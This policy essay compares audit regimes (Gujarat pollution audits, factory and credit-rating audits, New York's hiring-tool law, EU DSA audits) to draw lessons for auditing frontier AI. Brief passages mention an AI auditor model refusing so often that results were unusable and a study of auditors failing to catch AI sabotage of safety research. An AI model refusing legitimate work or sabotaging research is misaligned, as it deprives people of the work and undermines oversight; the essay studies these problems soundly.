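In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, because government inspections did not seem to be working. Each plant hires and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

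The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

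Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and kept the other 240 on the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
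2. **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. **Backchecks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

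Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants on the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Those auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56 per cent were. The researchers used the difference, 29 percentage points, as their estimate of how often auditors falsely reported compliance.

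The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney gases, auditors on the old system placed 73 per cent of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors reported 7 per cent of readings over the limit, compared with 59 per cent for the colleges. Many auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass and high enough to be believable.

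Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

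The regulator's behaviour probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had the plant's power cut off more than 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more to fear than the others. An honest audit of an AI developer might change little if no one had the power or will to act on it.

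The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They also estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

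### The same auditors under two systems

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants on the new system than at plants on the old one. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems because firms had volunteered for the new one, which might have attracted the more honest firms. In the first year 9 of 42 firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did.

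The difference between the two sets of plants cannot be explained by some firms being honest by nature, by extra income making firms more scrupulous, or by firms behaving better because researchers were studying them, since any of these would have affected all of a firm's work. A stricter version of the comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each auditor's reading, gives a result in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

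The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered. Every plant on the new system got all four, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants chose them, a plant could still look for a lenient one. With backchecks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Without any checking, auditors paid a higher fee might keep the extra money instead of spending it on better audits.

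Some separate evidence supports linking pay to accuracy. Reported pollution at plants on the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that auditors became more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The result therefore supports the four changes as a package and doesn't prove that changing who pays is enough. A scheme in which AI developers paid into a common fund but still picked their own auditors would copy only one of the four. The experiment is stronger evidence that formal safeguards can fail. Gujarat had certification, rotation and the threat of losing the certificate, all of which appear in proposals for AI auditing. Rotation probably did little because the next firm needed the plant's business as much as the last one had.

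Gujarat differs from frontier AI in many ways, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest that auditors may care more about their reputations in a market with few firms, but add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

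### Doubling government inspections

If private auditors are unreliable, a government could send more of its own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the same regulator by assigning extra inspections to a randomly chosen group of plants. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, recently retired staff of the regulator did the extra inspections, raising the number per plant from about two to four a year.

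Plants given extra inspections complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the extra inspections were assigned at random, while the regulator normally inspects the plants it suspects. Half of the plants would usually receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator had poor information about who was polluting, and better monitoring would have helped it.

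Together, the two experiments suggest that a regulator may gain more from accurate reports than from extra visits. They do not directly compare private and public auditors, because nobody assigned some plants to officials and others to publicly appointed firms.

A government overseeing AI has so few companies to oversee that it could visit them all, but it would still have to choose which models, internal systems and safety claims to examine. Random checks help catch dishonest auditors, who can't predict them, but may be a poor way to find the most dangerous model. A public body might therefore use random selection for its backchecks and its own judgement for everything else.

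### Factory audits for global brands

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) mention the case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* to explain why they wanted to know what makes such audits more or less strict.

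One study used the records of 16,795 audits that a large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether factories followed the codes of conduct of the brands they supplied, on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. They recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
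|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more auditing course | 2% more |
| The most experienced member has worked longer at the company | More, though each extra year adds less |
| Someone on the team has a postgraduate degree | No clear difference |
| The team includes women, instead of only men | About 5–7% more |

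These are associations, although the study rules out some obvious alternative explanations. It compares each factory with itself at different times, so permanent differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the result. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that strict auditors went to the worst factories.

The results on who pays are harder to interpret because the brand usually decided who paid, and a brand that makes its suppliers pay may also care less about strict audits. A brand might also start charging a supplier once it trusts the supplier to behave, and auditors would then have fewer violations to find. Interviews suggested that brands did not decide on this basis, but the researchers could not rule out every such explanation, and they call for randomised experiments. They also had no backchecks like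 those in Gujarat, where a second reading showed when an auditor's number was false. Without them, a short list of violations at a clothing factory could mean either a lenient auditor or a good factory.

The 8 per cent difference is small compared with what happened in Gujarat, possibly because the brands usually kept control of the process even when suppliers paid, so suppliers had little chance to shop around for an auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of AI proposals that deal only with payment.

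The figures for repeat visits and training are relevant to how often AI auditors should rotate. A returning auditor may miss the same things again or become friendly with the managers. But an AI auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, and replacing her every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about the client is expensive. California's greenhouse gas rules require companies to change verifiers every six years. The loss from a repeat visit in the factory study was only 4 per cent, so a term of a few years seems more sensible for AI than a new auditor for every model.

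In a wider review of research on private auditors, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel list five conditions under which auditors tend to be more lenient: a long relationship with the company, direct payment by it, the chance to sell it further services, poor training, and more competition from other auditors. The finding on competition is a problem for regulatory markets unless the government can tell when a private regulator has let standards slip.

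### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, Scholl's main precedent, judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower now usually pays for its own rating. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the change as a natural experiment.

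One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged the companies it rated, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain or the company had more reason to want a good rating. The comparison with Moody's rules out a general improvement in the bonds as the cause, but not other changes that may have occurred at S&P that year.

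Higher ratings are also not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same historical change and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Agencies that charged companies became better at predicting default relative to those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings tended to precede higher profits. The paper's explanation is that companies share more private information with agencies they have hired.

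The same could be true of AI. A developer might show a hired auditor things it would hide from an auditor it did not choose, and the hired auditor's more favourable report might then be correct. This is an advantage of letting developers choose their auditors when access is voluntary, but it would mostly disappear if a law gave publicly appointed auditors the same access.

More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. In 2005, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on these terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further step down to A- would have cost up to $225,000 a year. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher,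 the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 26 per cent lower.

Herpfer and Maturana compared costs at different points in the life of the same loan, so the result does not depend on which companies chose these loans. They also considered whether companies with more to lose were hiding bad news, but found the same behaviour after a public collapse in commodity prices, so bias is the most likely explanation. All the borrowers paid for their ratings, however, so the study shows the effect of a paying client having more at stake but does not test what would happen if someone else paid.

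The agencies behaved in much the same way from 2001 to 2016. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over ratings they had inflated before the 2008 financial crisis, and they renewed their promises to rate accurately, but Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that the bias weakened afterwards. This suggests that punishing AI verifiers after a scandal may not be enough to keep them honest.

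Changing the payer may also replace one bias with another. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants rated companies on behalf of investors. Their ratings tended to favour the client's financial position, though less so when the company had more sophisticated investors. A public body that pays for AI audits could have preferences too. A ministry trying to attract AI companies might hope for reassuring reports, and one seeking a bigger budget might hope for alarming ones.

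### Which AI audits allow backchecks

The Gujarat system depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. The colleges repeated them with the same equipment and procedures at the same chimney or drain, and compared the results. Some of the work in an AI audit can be repeated in this way, but much of it cannot.

| Audit task | Whether a second auditor can repeat it | What a different result could mean |
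|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark | Yes, on the same version with the same prompts and settings | An error, a false report or chance |
| Confirming a known way around the safeguards | Yes, if the developer keeps the tested version | A false report or a difference in settings |
| Searching for new ways around the safeguards | Only in part | The second team may be more skilled or luckier |
| Checking who approved a release | Yes, if the original records survive | The first auditor missed or misreported something |
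| Studying effects on users | Yes, but slowly and at high cost | An error or a difference between participants |
| Watching a training run | Only through records once it is over | An error or incomplete records |
| Judging whether safeguards are adequate | No, a second auditor can only give another opinion | Bias or reasonable disagreement |

Even when a test is repeatable, two teams can get different results by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor reports dangerous answers to 5 per cent of 500 requests, and a second team sends 500 new requests of the same kind and gets dangerous answers to 8 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about one time in twenty, and it would be unfair to punish the auditor for it. If the gap averaged 3 points across ten such comparisons, always in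 the developer's favour, the standard error of the average would be about 0.5 points and chance would be a very poor explanation.

The researchers in Gujarat had thousands of readings from hundreds of plants, whereas a frontier AI auditor may have only two or three clients. A public body could partly make up for the small number by repeating many separate tests from each audit, though tests of the same model are likely to share some errors.

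A backcheck could also disagree with an honest audit because it was run under different conditions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models audited other models, sometimes with extra material such as transcripts or a real codebase. The material an auditor had could affect what it drew out of a model. In one set of tests, an auditor model refused so often that the researchers had usable results only from the runs with the codebase.

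For a backcheck to work, auditors would need to record their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist that covers an auditor's access and tools, how she was selected, and whether the company has paid her before. The developer would also need to preserve the exact model the auditor tested, including its filters and settings. Developers update their products often, so a law would probably have to require this.

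The harder problem is that an AI auditor can be lenient without inventing any numbers. She can leave out the test most likely to embarrass her client, stop looking for weaknesses after a week, or call a serious flaw "moderate". A backcheck could still confirm every figure in her report. Paying her for accuracy might even make this worse by encouraging her to concentrate on the parts of the audit that someone can repeat.

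A public body could deal with some of this by commissioning a complete second audit and letting the new team choose its own tests. If six developers each released four major models a year, repeating 20 per cent of the audits would add only about five a year. Two teams could honestly disagree about a judgement, so the public body would have to look for auditors who were repeatedly more lenient than their peers.

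Planted faults are an alternative. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution varies enough by itself. In an AI audit, a public body could arrange for a developer to remove a filter from one product or a signature from one safety document. The public body would then know the right answer in advance, even where repeating the auditor's work would only produce a second opinion. But the developer would have to know about the fault and might tell the auditor.

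Brundage and colleagues rely more on rules about conflicts of interest. They propose public registers of conflicts, limits on auditors selling other services, and waiting periods before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits. They recognise that even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may think that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the developer. Their rules cover some things that Gujarat's did not, but the experiment suggests the rules will work better if someone also checks the audits and the developer can't choose the auditor.

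### Experiments on AI auditors

Researchers have begun to run experiments on people who audit AI, but no experiment published by late 2026 appears to have randomly varied who chooses or pays the auditor. The existing studies mostly measure auditors' skill. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had 71 students from one university course try to make generative AI systems misbehave, with and without help from AI assistants. The students' success rates varied widely. If professionals' rates also vary widely, a public body that rechecked their work could easily mistake a less skilled auditor for a dishonest one.

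In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 ordinary users spent three weeks looking for problems in generative AI, and 84 online workers checked their reports. This shows that other people can review at least some findings about a model's outputs. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) covers 104 audits in which the researchers knew the right answer but did not vary the auditors' incentives.

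A study like that could be adapted to test how payment affects auditors. Researchers could give professional auditors identical material with known faults, and tell half of them that the company would decide whether to hire them again and the other half that a public body would. This would isolate the effect of who controls future work, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. The test would be artificial, since a real contract is worth far more than a research fee. Enough companies build products on AI models that a government could run a more realistic trial, assigning auditors to them at random and comparing the results.

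## How mandatory audits of algorithms have worked in New York City and the European Union

Two laws already require companies to hire private auditors for their algorithms, under public supervision. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers very large online platforms and search engines, such as TikTok and Google Search. Neither law was designed for frontier AI, but under both, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as it would under the leading proposals for independent verification.

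### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, as Mayuga (2025), the commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the product, apart from the audit fee.

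The duty falls on the employer, not the software vendor. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that most vendors are probably based outside the city's jurisdiction.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool puts 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants through to an interview. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate:

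- Men: 30% ÷ 30% = 1
- Women: 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require the auditor to look at age or disability.

American regulators customarily treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so 0.67 would attract their attention. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish 0.67, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor only has to report the numbers, so the exercise is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense.

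Groves and colleagues say the law relies on openness instead. Job applicants are supposed to avoid biased tools, and employers are supposed to buy fairer ones to protect their reputations. This can work only if applicants can find the audits.

### Missing reports

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for employers' audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023, as a determined job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

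The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets this definition. Two companies could rank applicants with the same software, and only one would need an audit if the other said its recruiters gave more weight to interviews.

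An employer without a report might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit it has decided not to publish. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. That would reduce discrimination only if its human recruiters, who do not have to be audited, were less biased than the software.

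A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one.

### What the published audits show

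Low impact ratios look much rarer when counted individually than when counted by audit. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because an audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, the chance of at least one low ratio in a report of 30 would be 1 − (377/386)³⁰, or about 51 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because low ratios probably cluster in certain reports.

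More seriously, both studies could examine only what employers chose to publish. Wright and colleagues report that people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost far more.

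Many audits also leave out applicants whose race or sex the employer did not record. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83 per cent of audits, and calculated how much they could matter. Suppose a group has *A* applicants, of whom the tool selects *S*, and there are *x* further applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate must lie between

S ÷ (A + x) and (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

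The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the ratio if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them. In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 50 of 200 Black applicants, or 25 per cent, and the highest rate for any group is 30 per cent, so the published ratio is 0.83. If the employer did not record the race of another 100 applicants, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.67, assuming the highest rate stays at 30 per cent.

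On these extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below the customary threshold of 0.8. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones in race and sex. The true share could be lower than either figure, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.83 has not shown that its tool would meet the threshold.

Some audits contain little or no information about the employer's own hiring. The rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, or use "test data" when there are too few past decisions to analyse. In one audit with test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the data gave every group the same selection rate. More than half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides each group's rate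 by that of the most successful group. If auditors disagree this much about how to calculate a simple ratio, they are unlikely to agree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate without detailed standards.

### How New York's auditors describe the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Some of the interviewees prepared companies' data for audits, some calculated the ratios and wrote the reports, some advised clients on how to reduce bias, and some certified other people's audits. Many did more than one of these jobs.

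The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise the client. Some thought that working closely with a client led to better data and therefore a better audit. Others thought that anyone who gave advice was no longer independent, and two preferred not to call themselves auditors for this reason. Two interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Local Law 144 was vague enough about independence that some employers had another department of the same company do the audit.

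Auditors often had difficulty getting data. Employers have the legal duty to comply, but the data is often held by vendors, who worried about revealing trade secrets and sensitive information. One interviewee called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Employers' own records could also be poor. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of the American population is.

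The same lack of guidance made it easy to cheat. One auditor said someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data "that would give stellar results". The auditor denied ever doing this, and the interviews don't show how often others do. A second auditor working from the same selected rows would get the same ratio, so a backcheck would catch this only if it started from the full set of applications.

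The interviewees saw some benefits in the audits, which made companies write down what their tools did and gave staff outside the technical teams a reason to discuss them. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Groves and colleagues are more critical, concluding that the law failed to create an effective audit system. They held their interviews in the law's first six months, so some of the failings may have been temporary, but a later state investigation also found serious problems.

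### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

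Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned auditors' independence, the quality of audits, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. The 17 violations are only potential, and the city declined to investigate them all fully, but the gap is still large for two public bodies looking at the same companies.

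The 32 companies the city examined were among the easiest to find, because all of them appeared in lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore did not cover employers that should have had an audit and did not publish one.

For those employers, the city relied mainly on complaints, and the complaints system barely worked. When state auditors tested the city's 311 helpline by calling to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Real complaints were very rare, but this is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. An applicant usually can't tell whether a tool rejected her or how much weight the employer gave its score.

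The department's difficulties resemble those that Mendelson predicts for agencies that supervise private auditors. The department knew it lacked technical expertise and could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help, but DLA Piper reports that it did not consult that office about potential violations. Sources also disagree about the department's powers under the law. Wright and colleagues say that it can't investigate without a complaint, while Timko and Schmidt report that it can but rarely does.

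The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better training and more help from technical experts. It rejected proposals to find out why so few people complain and to look for violations in other ways. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025, though Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare, which implies that there were some. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still advised employers not to assume that little enforcement means low risk. It also notes that Connecticut's new law on hiring tools borrows from New York's but requires notices, not bias audits.

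### How the European audits work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one, so companies don't decide for themselves whether the rules cover them. At least once a year, each designated company must hire an independent auditor to assess whether it complies with the DSA. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits. They range from giving users a way to report illegal content to reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate.

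The auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend how the platform could comply. Auditors have also issued "disclaimers", in which they decline to reach any conclusion. The platform publishes the report, with sensitive details removed where necessary, and a second document on how it will respond to the recommendations.

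The Commission can use the reports as evidence, but it makes its own legal findings and decides on fines. It has also set rules for the audits. Platforms pay their own auditors, and EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the rules include the steps a platform must take to verify its auditor's skills and independence.

Companies published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024. Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had carried out 17 of the audits. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact, a journal linked to KPMG, counts 18 of the 19 reports as negative. Gjorgjiev (2026), in the same journal, names Wikipedia as the exception and reports that 19 of the 23 services in scope received negative opinions in the second round a year later.

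A report counts as negative if the platform fails even a few of its many obligations, so these high figures don't necessarily mean the auditors were strict. The auditors were gentler on the broadest duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that in the first round only one company, X, received negative conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the second round, duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

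### How auditors read vague duties

Many of the DSA's requirements are open to interpretation. Platforms must, for instance, deal with users' complaints in a "timely" way and suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what they thought such words required. But EY agreed in its contract with Meta to give no legal interpretations, and wrote in its audit report on Facebook that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's job. In the report, EY mostly repeated the legal text and added Meta's own definition where Meta had supplied one, such as "within 72 hours" for "timely".

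The result of an audit can depend largely on how the company defines the law's terms. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In Meta's audits, "reasonable certainty" was based on the age that the user had given. A 13-year-old who gave an adult's date of birth would therefore count as an adult, and Meta could show her advertising based on profiling and still pass the audit.

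Holznagel argues that these auditors assessed compliance with the platform's reading of the law rather than with the law itself. He accepts that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would sometimes disagree, but thinks this would help regulators and courts work out what the duties mean. An accounting firm might reply that its staff are not judges and that a client could sue over a wrong interpretation. That is a reason for the Commission to define more of the terms itself, since leaving the definitions to the platform is the worst option. Publishing the definitions did at least let outsiders see and criticise them.

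The auditors also differed in what evidence they accepted. Platforms must let users change how the recommendation system chooses content for them. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY said it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. It passed YouTube but did not publish how much the recommendations had changed.

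Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their evidence reach negative conclusions, while those who make unsupported claims reach positive conclusions. Four reports by two firms are not enough to establish this, since KPMG may just be stricter than EY. The researchers also had access only to the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing.

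The evidence is clearer that the accounting firms avoided judging the algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte. The firms mainly inspected documents, interviewed staff and watched procedures, which are standard methods in financial auditing. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to also set up simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite a study that used TikTok accounts which had never posted a comment. For 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor would be unlikely to find this error by reading TikTok's policies.

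### Withheld opinions and X's change of auditor

When the Commission is already investigating whether a platform has met a duty, auditors often give no conclusion on that duty. EY did this for 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG for six in its audit of TikTok. An industry group to which both firms belong had advised auditors to do so, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason.

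It is hard to establish whether the Commission finds breaches that auditors miss. The best test would be to compare its decisions with auditors' conclusions on the same duties, but the auditors reached no conclusion on many of those duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It had not yet decided whether X had also broken its duties on systemic risk, an area where X's first auditor had been unusually critical.

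That auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry group's advice. It reached conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. For example, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

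X's change of auditor fits Scholl's prediction that companies will prefer undemanding auditors, and nothing in the DSA prevented it. But one change can't show how common the problem is, and X may have had other reasons, such as price. Of the 19 companies in both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. The other 17 may have been happy with their auditors, but the number of switches doesn't show whether those auditors were honest or lenient.

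### The two laws compared

| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that decide their tool is covered | Services that the Commission designates |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Compliance with a long list of legal duties |
| Standard | A precise formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, many of them vague |
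| Who selects the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | A report and the platform's response |
| Enforcement | Mostly after complaints; fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation | Commission investigations, which can take years; much larger fines |

The EU's law is better designed than New York's in at least one respect. The Commission names the companies covered, so everyone knows which reports to expect, whereas nobody can list the missing reports in New York. When most of the EU's second-round reports came out in late 2025, Gjorgjiev could identify the two that were missing, Temu's and XNXX's.

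New York City's law specifies what auditors must calculate but not what result is acceptable, so even a technically perfect audit may have no consequences. The DSA requires auditors to decide whether a platform complies but leaves much of the meaning of compliance open, and most auditors have let the platforms define it. A developer's legal duty to "adequately" reduce catastrophic risks would have the same weakness as the DSA unless a public body defined what was adequate.

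### Lessons for audits of advanced AI

The European audits are a closer comparison for frontier AI than New York's, because both involve a few very large companies, complicated systems that change often, and risks that are hard to define. A law on advanced AI could copy the EU by naming the developers it covers, or by setting a threshold that outsiders can check. Scope could still be a problem for individual models. If a developer could decide for itself whether an internal version or an update needed an audit, a missing report would again not prove that it had broken the law.

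The DSA also shows that a legal right of access is not enough. Platforms must give auditors all relevant data, including data on their algorithms, but the largest audit firms still declined to give assurance on how those algorithms worked. Frontier AI auditors with white-box access might also decline to assess how models work if the law let them pass a developer on its paperwork. Specialists such as METR might be more willing than accounting firms to examine the technology. A law could also require certain tests and say whether auditors must reach a conclusion while a regulator is investigating. If it required a conclusion, it would need to protect auditors from lawsuits when the regulator later disagreed in good faith.

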